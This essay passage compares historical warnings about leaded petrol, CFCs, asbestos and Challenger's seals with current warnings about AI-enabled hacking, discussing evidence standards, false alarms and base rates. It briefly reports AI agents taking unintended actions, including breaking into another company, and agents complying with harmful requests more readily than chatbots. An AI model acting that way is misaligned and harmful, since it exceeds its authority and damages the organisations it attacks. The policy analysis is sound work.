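# Technology Warnings That Came Before the Harm, and Whether AI Hacking Fits the Pattern

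## What separates a warning, a demonstration and a harm

People have often warned that a new technology would do damage before it had done any. Leaded petrol and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer both drew such warnings, and AI hacking is drawing them now. In August 2026, more than a hundred people and companies signed an open letter saying that AI-enabled cyberattacks could soon put hospitals, technology firms and other businesses at risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

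A technological danger can pass through three stages. The first is a warning, when somebody argues from theory or a model that a harm could happen. The second is a demonstration, when somebody shows, on purpose or by accident, that it can happen. The third is the harm itself, when people lose money, health or lives. At each stage a manufacturer, a regulator or a minister has to decide whether to act, based on a different kind of evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

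### Five terms and a hotel lock

Suppose a company sells hotels a door lock that opens to a radio signal from the guest's key card. In the first year, an engineer at another firm writes to the company that the card sends the same code every time, so a thief in the corridor could record the code and play it back later. Nobody has done this yet. The letter is a *theoretical warning*, a claim based on reasoning or models, rather than observed harm, that a technology will cause harm.

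A theoretical warning can be strong. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm, and they count such predictions as evidence alongside observed damage. The strength of a theoretical warning depends on the reasoning behind it. The company should worry much more if the engineer has measured the card's signal than if the engineer is guessing.

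In the second year, a student builds the recorder out of cheap parts and opens one of the locks on stage at a conference. This is a *demonstrated capability*, proof in a test or a real event that a technology can do the feared thing, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The company can no longer say that the attack is impossible, but it still does not know how many thieves will use it or how much they will steal. It also does not know whether those thieves would have got in through the window anyway. That is a question of *marginal risk*, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

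In the fourth year, thieves use copies of the student's device to burgle rooms in six hotels. The guests' losses are a *realized harm*, meaning damage to people, property or institutions that investigators can trace to the technology. Tracing matters because a guest at one of those hotels whose watch is missing may have left it in a taxi.

If the lock had counted the signals it received and rejected any repeat, and the engineer had not known this, the letter would have been a *false alarm*, a warning whose predicted harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted on it. If the company had believed the engineer and replaced the code system in every lock before any thief tried to open one, the result would have been *prevented harm*, meaning harm that did not occur because people acted on the warning.

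A false alarm about a hotel lock and a prevented harm look the same from the outside, because no thief robs a room in either case. Five years later, a board member asks why the company spent so much on a danger that never came. People tend to assume that a well-handled danger was never serious. To find out whether it was, someone has to take the lock apart and work out what would have happened without the repair.

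In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner set a demanding test for what they call a regulatory false positive. The authorities must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must show with at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 per cent on the scale they use, that the activity did not pose that risk. They call an alarm that led to no measures an "unregulated alarm". "False alarm" covers both categories and also requires evidence that the suspected risk was absent. Hansen and Tickner found many supposed false alarms in which critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

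Other writers on AI use terms such as "warning shot", "fire alarm" and "warning sign", and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that people use them inconsistently. On one definition, a warning shot has to be a global catastrophe. A fire alarm need not cause any damage, but it must make it common knowledge that it is time to act. AI Impacts' list of warning signs includes both the Chernobyl disaster and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody and still contributed to opposition to genetically modified organisms in Europe. Both events changed policy, but only Chernobyl was a harm. Grouping them under one term makes it hard to ask whether policy should change before a harm or after it.

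### When a dismissed warning fits the pattern

After almost any disaster, someone can search old files and find a memo that raised concerns, and people generally think past events were more predictable than they were. A case therefore counts as a wrongly dismissed warning only if it meets four conditions.

1. **Somebody gave a specific warning in advance.** It named the technology and the kind of damage. "Electronic locks will end in tears" would not do.
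2. **The grounds were available at the time.** The engineer could have shown the company the repeating code. A fortune-teller who foresaw the thefts could have shown it nothing.
3. **Somebody decided to set the warning aside.** A person with the power to act received it and chose to do nothing, or to wait for proof. If the post office lost the engineer's letter, the company made no such choice.
4. **Harm followed by roughly the mechanism foretold.** If the thieves got in by bribing the night clerk, the thefts do not vindicate the engineer.

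*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies on environmental, workplace and consumer hazards. It required its contributors to make part of this distinction explicit by dating the early warnings and analysing how people had used the information or failed to use it.

Famous disasters meet the four conditions to different degrees. A former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists several in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor had warned that cold weather could weaken the O-rings, the seals in the joints of its booster rockets. This case comes about as close as any can to meeting all four conditions. The "Phoenix memo" of summer 2001 fits less well because it reported an unusual number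 of suspicious people at Arizona flight schools but did not describe the attacks that followed on September 11.

The third condition also excludes cases in which nobody in charge saw the danger. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures of detection from failures of action. Governments were slow to act against COVID-19 in early 2020 partly because they had not recognised that the virus had crossed a critical threshold, which is mostly a failure of detection. The gene-edited babies announced in China in 2018 illustrate a failure of action. Scientists had debated such editing for years and broadly agreed that it was not ready, but no binding rule stopped the scientist who went ahead. Better monitoring and testing help when nobody has noticed a danger, but they do little when everybody has noticed it and nobody has the duty or authority to stop it.

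The line can be hard to draw in practice. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and reached up to a tenth of the early internet within a day. The GW Regulatory Studies Center classes this as a failure of detection because, in its view, nobody had considered such an event plausible. Bommasani and colleagues write instead that researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses long before, and that policymakers kept responding to incidents one at a time. The label depends on whether one counts what researchers knew or what officials knew.

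### Software flaws, exploits and AI agents

Bengio and colleagues define hacking as exploiting weaknesses in a computer system, network or program to gain unauthorised access, disrupt operations or extract information. Such a weakness is called a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone break its security. NIST's *vulnerability*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, lists more than a dozen definitions, one of them as broad as "the inability to withstand adversity". According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, part of a guide to handling software flaws, vulnerabilities can come from design decisions, system configuration or unexpected interactions between systems, as well as from programming mistakes. Their consequences range from a stranger reading private data to physical injury.

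An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break in or cause damage. In the hotel, the repeating code is the vulnerability and the student's recorder is the exploit. The engineering association IEEE explains that a flaw leads to harm only if somebody is able to exploit it and has a way to reach it.

A *patch* is a correction the maker issues to close a vulnerability, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A *zero-day vulnerability* is a flaw the maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

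A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bommasani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples for March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken both. An *AI agent* is an AI model set up to take many steps towards a goal using software tools. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent, could book a reservation or order groceries with little human oversight.

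An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings as well as its model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), all of these have to be safe, and agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models used as chatbots. A test in a chat window can therefore miss what a model will do once it has tools.

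An agent in a laboratory that finds a vulnerability and writes a working exploit for it has demonstrated a capability. Breaking into a company's live systems is also a demonstration, and it is a realized harm to the extent that the company can point to damage.

### The argument in three premises

Many who want stronger measures against AI hacking reason from history. Their argument has three premises:

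1. People in authority wrongly dismissed earlier warnings of this kind.
2. AI hacking resembles those earlier cases.
3. A demonstrated capability therefore calls for a change of policy, even though large-scale harm has not yet occurred.

The former agency head in the Oman Observer argues that institutions discount evidence because acting before a danger is certain seems costly or alarmist, and that people find recent AI incidents easy to dismiss because no consequential harm followed. In those incidents, AI agents took actions their makers did not intend, including a break-in at another company. The former agency head therefore wants the US government to convene a weekly council on AI risks that forces decisions before the evidence is complete.

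Each premise can fail on its own. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) offers support for the first from the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It quotes a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that on tobacco it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to a California AI bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

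The premise would fail if people remember such cases only because the harm arrived, and forget the false alarms. It could also fail if the warnings were not "wrongly" dismissed. A dismissal that turned out badly may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time, and only unreasonable dismissals show a fault in how institutions treat warnings.

The second premise could be false even if its advocates have the history right. Lead in petrol poisoned people without anyone intending it, whereas hacking requires a hacker, or at least an agent pursuing some goal. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, groups the AI warnings with the cyber-catastrophe scenarios that officials, think tanks and security vendors have produced for thirty years. RUSI's *AI and Cyber*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that exaggerated fear of cyber threats has led to misguided policy in the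 past. On this view, the warnings about AI hacking resemble earlier warnings that did not come true. Bommasani and colleagues, who rely on historical comparison themselves, concede that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel.

Someone could accept both of these premises and still reject the third. A demonstration shows that something is possible, but whether a government should respond also depends on the marginal risk, the downsides of the response and whether it would work. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would leave the existing rules alone until people understand the marginal risks of AI. They reply that too high a standard of proof can block the rules that would uncover the proof.

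The third premise can also hold without the other two. A lock company that has watched a student open its lock on stage has a reason to act, whatever happened to other companies' locks.

Whether a demonstration justifies a change of policy depends on the change. A government could require developers to report what their models can do. It could set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability set in advance at which a developer or regulator must take stated measures. Or it could ban a model's release. The same demonstration may be more than enough to justify a reporting requirement but far from enough to justify a ban. The *precautionary principle*, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protective measures, permits any of these policies but does not determine which to choose.

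## Four earlier warnings and what followed them

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, helped develop leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that later thinned the ozone layer. Before most of the harm had happened, scientists worked out that each product was likely to cause it. With asbestos and the space shuttle Challenger, the people in charge already had physical evidence of danger (scarred lungs and scorched seals) but discounted it.

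### Leaded petrol

An engine gets more power from its petrol if it compresses the fuel more before burning it. But in the engines of the early 1920s, highly compressed fuel ignited too soon and the engine "knocked". In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. That much lead cost a penny, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005). General Motors began selling leaded petrol in February 1923, and the following year General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey joined forces in the Ethyl Corporation.

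Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that leaded petrol was "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz trace the government's response in *A 'Gift of God'?*. An assistant surgeon general wanted the service to run experiments. The director of the division concerned objected that these might take a year, and that ordinary use of the petrol would show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont's chairman about the danger, Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had developed leaded petrol, replied that it had received serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that nobody could detect lead in the average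 street.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation had asked for and received the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication.

In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 more had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. The New York Times found over 300 further cases at a DuPont plant, where poisoned workers snatched at imaginary insects. Historians count between 11 and 19 deaths across all the plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its findings from animal tests and called the danger to people in the street "seemingly remote". Critics included Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on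 lead poisoning at work. According to Kovarik, they pointed out that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

The additive had killed people, but only those who handled it in concentrated form. Petrol sold at filling stations contained about one part in 1,300 of the additive, and scientists' warning that its exhaust would slowly poison the public was still theoretical. The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers and said that motorists and pedestrians were safe.

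The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called industry, doctors and trade unions to a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. He told them at the start that no federal law allowed him to stop the sales. Most of the argument in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) is about who had to prove what.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, calculated that someone who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of street air in a ten-hour day would take in about half a milligram of lead. He and a colleague had measured carbon monoxide in street air at about one part in 10,000, and exhaust from leaded petrol carried a little over a milligram of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. One expert had put the daily dose that would almost certainly cause lead poisoning at one milligram. Henderson granted that the true intake would be lower if some of the lead stuck in the silencer.

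Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50 per cent further. He said the companies could not act on "a remote probability" and that the decision must rest on "not fears but facts". But if refiners treated all the country's petrol, cars would scatter some 50,000 tons of lead a year, and Joseph Aub of Harvard thought somebody should first prove this harmless.

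The industry's evidence was mostly an absence of complaints. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales should have brought some poisonings to light. Few people knew that he was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Henderson replied that 999 ordinary doctors in 1,000 would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. A Pennsylvania physician raised a more awkward point in the industry's favour, asking where investigators would get their clinical data if nobody made or sold the petrol. Henderson answered that investigators could still supply garages for a large experiment if general sales stopped.

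The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales when the conference ended, and Cumming appointed a committee of scientists. In seven months they studied 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol and others who did not. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its use. They also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people, and urged the government to keep studying the question with public money.

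For the next forty years, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the lead additive. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, led the work. He argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain threshold, citing the lead he had found in farmers outside Mexico City, far from traffic. The geochemist Clair Patterson undermined that argument in 1965. While trying to date the Earth from the lead in meteorites, he had found lead contaminating everything in his laboratory. He concluded that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, which meant that the levels Kehoe had measured as normal were largely due to pollution.

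The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973, as Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who drafted it, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. National surveys from 1976 onwards showed that Americans' blood lead closely tracked the falling use of lead in petrol, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990). The industry had asked for this evidence about the general public in 1925, but researchers could collect it only because the government had begun to remove the lead. Europe phased out leaded petrol mostly between 1998 and 2005. United Nations agencies have since overseen its removal from cars in every country, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

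At the peak in the 1970s, cars put 200,000 tonnes or more of lead into American air each year. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* includes an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the living US population's IQ by a total of about 824 million points, or roughly two and a half points per person.

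Leaded petrol easily meets the first two conditions for a wrongly dismissed warning. Clark and Henderson named the substance, the route and the slow build-up, and anybody could check Henderson's arithmetic. It meets the fourth condition only roughly, because the speakers at the conference talked mainly about poisoning in workers and city dwellers, while the largest harm was to the brains of children who had no obvious symptoms. It fits the third condition worst. In 1925 sales stopped, a committee looked for harm and found little, and its members asked for more research, so officials did not simply dismiss the warning. The clearest dismissals came in 1922, when an official preferred to test the danger through public use, and after 1926, when nobody in government paid for the follow-up research.

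### The ozone layer

CFCs cooled refrigerators, puffed up foam and propelled the contents of spray cans. Manufacturers valued them because they did not burn, were not toxic in normal use and reacted with almost nothing. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where such stable chemicals would end up. In a paper in *Nature* in June 1974, they argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so the molecules last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

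- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Overall, one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom become two ordinary oxygen molecules (O₃ + O → 2O₂). The chlorine atom is a catalyst. It emerges unchanged, so it can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before a different reaction binds it in another compound. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer.

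The warning was almost purely theoretical, since nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone or found the predicted chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory and estimated that continued releases would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. Its committee thought the government could still wait up to two years for better measurements before regulating.

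Some governments acted early. Oregon's ban on CFC spray cans took effect in 1977, and a US ban on most of them followed in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden brought in their own restrictions, while the European Community agreed only to a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. These measures left refrigeration, foams and industrial cleaning almost untouched, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. The forecasts had also become less alarming. The Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss rose to about 16 per cent in 1979 but fell to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

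In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200 in little more than a decade. (Three hundred units would make a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick at ground level.) The Survey had been taking these readings since 1957 for general research, and the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* calls the discovery "essentially serendipitous".

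AI Impacts lists the hole as something that scientists had predicted. They had predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but no model had forecast the loss of a third of it, over one continent, in one season of the year. The models dealt with reactions between gases. In those reactions most of the chlorine soon ends up in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. The Antarctic stratosphere in winter is so cold that clouds form in it, and on the surface of the cloud particles the two compounds react with each other:

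- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Chlorine gas builds up in the dark, and the first spring sunlight splits it into atoms. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described in 1974 could not have caused all the ozone loss that follows, because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height over the pole. Most of the ozone loss there comes from a different cycle, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together, sunlight breaks up the pair, and both chlorine atoms react with ozone again. This cycle turns ozone into ordinary oxygen (2O₃ → 3O₂) without needing free oxygen atoms.

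Chemists had proposed most of this by the summer of 1987, but other scientists still suspected that winds or the solar cycle had caused the hole. On 16 September 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Research aircraft were flying into the hole that month. Their measurements, which showed ozone dropping sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, became public only after the signing. Later amendments required a near-complete phase-out, with a 1996 deadline for richer countries.

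The treaty prevented most of the harm. AI Impacts cites a United Nations estimate that a 10 per cent loss of ozone would cause 300,000 extra cases of non-melanoma skin cancer and 4,500 of melanoma. The loss peaked at a few per cent over the latitudes where most people live. The Antarctic hole still opens every spring and is expected to do so until about 2066, according to the 2022 international scientific assessment.

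The ozone warning therefore only partly fits the pattern of a dismissed warning. Molina and Rowland's warning was specific, and other chemists could test each of its reactions in a laboratory. Some governments acted on theory alone within four years, while others delayed or did the minimum. The warning met the fourth condition only in part. It identified the right chemicals, but CFCs destroyed ozone in a place and by a reaction that it did not include. The theoretical warning was also too mild. In 1984 the best models underestimated the ozone loss that had already occurred over Halley Bay, whereas critics of such warnings usually stress that models may exaggerate.

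### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that Victorian factories spun into insulation and fireproof cloth. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, placed asbestos work among the trades with an "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers" in her report for 1898. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged, glass-like particles.

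The following year a London physician, Montague Murray, treated a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the last survivor of ten men from the same workroom. The man died in 1900, and Murray found his lungs badly scarred. Murray described the case to a government committee on industrial diseases in 1906, adding that he understood factories now took more trouble to keep the dust down. The committee left asbestos off the list of diseases for which workers could claim compensation. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector, Denis Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos mill in Normandy.

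The British government did not commission a proper survey until the late 1920s. Edward Merewether and Charles Price examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that about a quarter of them had scarred lungs. The share rose steeply with time spent in the trade. Rules on dust extraction followed in 1931, covering factories that made asbestos goods but not the shipyards and building sites where many more people cut and fitted those goods.

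Asbestos also causes cancer, which nobody had warned of in 1898. In 1955 Richard Doll found that men who had worked for 20 years or more in the dustiest parts of one English factory had about ten times the usual rate of lung cancer. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and colleagues linked mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, to asbestos in South Africa. Some of their patients had only lived near the mines. According to Needleman and Gee, asbestos manufacturers had asked for early studies of their workers to use "tumour" or "malignancy" instead of "cancer".

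Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in the mid-1980s and white asbestos in 1999, and a ban across the European Union took effect in 2005. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1989, lost in court two years later, and banned the last type still in use in 2024. Because mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, deaths have continued long after exposure ended. Julian Peto and colleagues forecast in 1999 that about 250,000 men in western Europe would die of mesothelioma over the following 35 years. The World Health Organization estimates that asbestos exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

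Deane's warning about asbestos reported injuries that doctors had already seen, so by 1898 some harm had been done and the question was how much more there would be. That makes the dismissal worse than in the other cases, but it also makes asbestos a poor guide to how authorities treat predictions. The fourth condition holds for the lung scarring that Deane and Murray described, but not for the cancers, which account for most of the deaths. If the authorities had acted on the scarring in 1900, they would also have prevented many of the cancers, which they did not yet know about.

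The 1906 committee had only one post-mortem and a report of better ventilation, and could reasonably have asked for more cases. It and the officials who came after it were wrong not to look for them. The European Environment Agency points out that methods for monitoring workers' health were "well within the capabilities of the day", but that nobody used them systematically on asbestos workers despite clear warnings between 1898 and the 1920s.

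### Challenger

Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two O-rings to hold back the burning gas. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had designed the joints to tighten under pressure. In a 1977 test they opened slightly instead, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center criticised the design in memos over the next two years. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned into one of the rings, though the design permitted no erosion.

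The shuttle came back safely, however, and so did the flights after it. In June 1986 the presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, explained how NASA and Thiokol came to accept the damage. Engineers calculated that gas could erode a ring by no more than about 0.09 inches. They found in the laboratory that a ring with a slightly deeper cut still sealed, and treated the difference as a safety margin. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that a bridge does not have a safety factor of three because a beam has cracked only a third of the way through. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the crack means that the designers have misunderstood something. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named the process "the normalization of deviance". In her account no one broke the rules, but each flight with a little damage made the next one seem normal.

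In January 1985, during the coldest shuttle launch up to then, the seals were at 53°F (12°C) and a significant amount of soot got past a primary O-ring for the first time. That July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his managers that a failed joint could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol and NASA officials met in August and agreed to look for a better seal while the shuttle kept flying.

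On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their reasoning. One of the worst leaks had occurred at 75°F (24°C), so the engineers could not show that cold was to blame. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Boisjoly told the commission that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

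The engineers had compared the temperatures only of flights that showed damage, and found no clear pattern. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The commission later found better evidence in the existing records by including the flights without damage. Only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had damaged rings, while every colder launch did. NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly another shuttle until September 1988.

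The Challenger engineers' warning was specific and based on evidence available at the time. Managers heard it and set it aside, and the joint failed as the engineers had feared. The case fits the pattern less well in other respects. It concerns one component on one morning, whereas leaded petrol and asbestos concern whole industries. The officials with the final say over the launch never learned of the previous evening's dispute, so only the managers below them dismissed the warning. The engineers also made a weaker case that night than the commission later made from the same records. Challenger is most relevant to how people respond to a demonstrated capability. The eroded rings had shown that hot gas could reach the seals, but NASA took the safe landings as proof that this did not matter.

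### Which reasons for waiting were reasonable

In all four cases, somebody pointed out that the feared harm had not happened yet. This is a fair observation, but how much it proves depends on whether anyone has looked in a way that would have found the harm. Hayhurst's 27 months of sales without complaints proved little, since lead accumulates slowly and most doctors could not have recognised a mild case of poisoning. The European Environment Agency found the same mistake in Britain's handling of mad cow disease. Officials gave assurances that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but nobody began an experiment to test this until 1989, three years after vets identified the disease. The experiment showed that cows did pass it on.

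Waiting for research is easier to defend if someone is doing the research and the wait has an end date. The National Academy of Sciences met both conditions in 1976, when it allowed two years for specific measurements. The 1926 committee also had good reasons for its answer. Rosner and Markowitz stress that the evidence was ambiguous and that most public health experts at the time wanted firm proof of harm before a ban. But nobody set a date for reopening the question, and the provisional permission lasted half a century.

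The Ethyl Corporation was wrong to claim that lead had no substitute. Kovarik shows that General Motors had studied ethyl alcohol as an anti-knock fuel, that Midgley had recommended it to other engineers in 1921 and 1922, and that two dozen countries were using it. Its drawbacks were its price and, for General Motors, a smaller profit. Had there been no substitute, the argument for lead would have been strong, because many geologists expected oil to run short and leaded fuel went further. The same argument was partly sound for CFCs. Manufacturers could replace them in deodorant cans within months, and many did, but replacing the coolant in refrigerators was much harder. The first bans covered aerosols but not refrigerants.

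Murray in 1906 and the 1926 committee both relied on precautions to make the danger manageable. Hamilton had already argued against this at the 1925 conference, saying that an employer can control conditions in a factory but nobody can control a whole country. In her experience, no lead trade had become entirely safe even under medical supervision. Dust rules did help in asbestos factories, but they gave no protection in places they did not cover.

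The weakest reason was NASA's demand for proof on the eve of the launch. The engineers were asking for a delay until the weather warmed up, which would have caused little disruption. Giving up a fuel additive or a fireproofing material is far more disruptive, so it is sensible to ask for better evidence first. NASA's managers asked for nearly conclusive evidence before they would accept a delay, even though seven lives were at risk.

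### What the European Environment Agency concluded

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection covers 14 hazards, including asbestos and CFCs, and a second volume in 2013 covers leaded petrol. The agency asked contributors to the first volume four questions: when the first credible scientific warning came; what regulators and others did or failed to do, and when; what the costs and benefits were; and what later decision-makers can learn. The first two questions also apply to Challenger, which is not one of the agency's cases.

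| Case | Early warning | First restrictions | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1924, city and state bans | from 1973, US limits |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1977–78, aerosol bans | 1987, Montreal Protocol |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British dust rules | 1999, full British ban |
| Challenger's seals | 1977 | none before the accident | 1986, shuttles grounded |

In the agency's cases, effective action usually came years or decades after the warning, and in a few cases more than a century after. In many of them, adequate information existed well before regulators acted, but it either did not reach the right people in time or they discounted it. Most authors could not answer the question about costs and benefits, and the editors doubted that anyone could credibly reduce the pros and cons to a single figure.

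The first of the agency's twelve lessons is to take ignorance as seriously as risk. The agency uses *risk* when people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them, *uncertainty* when they have no sound basis for the probabilities, and *ignorance* when some of the outcomes have not occurred to them. Lead in the streets was a case of uncertainty in 1925. The effect of CFCs on ozone was a case of ignorance for everyone before 1974, and only research could have revealed it. The agency uses a separate term, "institutional ignorance", when somebody has the information but the decision-makers do not. The senior NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch were in that position and needed to be told what others already knew, which required no new research.

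The agency thinks regulators can act even when they know nothing about how a chemical might cause harm. CFCs were artificial, long-lasting and certain to spread around the globe, so anyone could have worked out that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. The agency suggests screening chemicals for such properties so that any surprises are smaller.

Several of the agency's other lessons apply to the 1925 conference. It advises regulators to examine the claimed benefits of a technology as closely as its risks, to compare it with alternatives, to stay independent of interested parties, and to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting on reasonable grounds for concern. It also advises them to state openly how much proof they require. Its examples range from "scientifically based suspicion" through "balance of evidence" to "beyond reasonable doubt", and each level distributes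 the harm from a mistake differently. Aub and Howard never agreed on a level in 1925, so they drew opposite conclusions from the same facts.

In the second volume, the European Environment Agency argues that by the time evidence is strong enough to establish cause and effect, the harm has usually spread and companies have invested too much to change course easily. It therefore recommends acting on weaker evidence. It also found that only about 1 per cent of the European Union's public research money for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying their possible hazards. The agency calls for legal protection for scientists who give early warnings. Clair Patterson, for example, lost research funding after challenging the lead industry. The agency also recommends making polluters pay for the damage and giving the public more say in which technologies to pursue.

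The European Environment Agency chose most of its cases because a warning had gone unheeded and harm had followed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often warnings turn out to be right. It also picked authors who, in its words, had "substantial involvement" in their subjects. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol, had spent much of his career establishing what lead does to children. Such authors know the evidence very well, but they are not neutral judges of the people who doubted it. The agency acknowledged that its first volume had left out false alarms, in which regulators acted on a danger that proved unreal, and it commissioned Hansen and Tickner's study of them for the second.

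## False alarms, and how often warnings prove right

Suppose that over fifty years people publish 1,000 warnings about new technologies, and new technologies cause 22 disasters. Twenty of the warnings come true, each predicting a different disaster, and nobody foresees the other two. Warnings then preceded about 91 per cent of the disasters (20 of 22), but only 2 per cent of the warnings were right (20 of 1,000). A historian who studies the disasters may well conclude that officials should listen to warnings more, while an official who looks at all the warnings may conclude the opposite.

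The historian and the official have both done the arithmetic correctly, but only the official has worked out the *base rate*, the share of all comparable warnings that proved right. The histories of leaded petrol, CFCs, asbestos and Challenger are the same kind of evidence as the historian's. Collecting more of them would not reveal the base rate, because a warning that came to nothing leaves no disaster to investigate.

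Warnings can be useful even when the base rate is low. Suppose each of the 1,000 warnings concerned a different product, out of 10,000 new products, and the other 9,000 products caused two disasters. That is a rate of about 0.02 per cent, so a product with a warning was 90 times as likely to cause a disaster. Whether to act on a 2 per cent chance depends on the stakes. If the disaster would cost £1 billion, a precaution that is certain to prevent it is worth up to £20 million.

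Some of the 980 warnings that did not come true may have been right, because people acted on them and prevented the harm. If there were 30 of these, then adding the 20 that came true makes 50 right warnings out of 1,000, a base rate of 5 per cent.

### Trains, electricity and the end of the world

People who doubt warnings often cite past warnings that now look silly. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo played down fears about AI by saying that people had once expected trains, electricity and much else to end the world.

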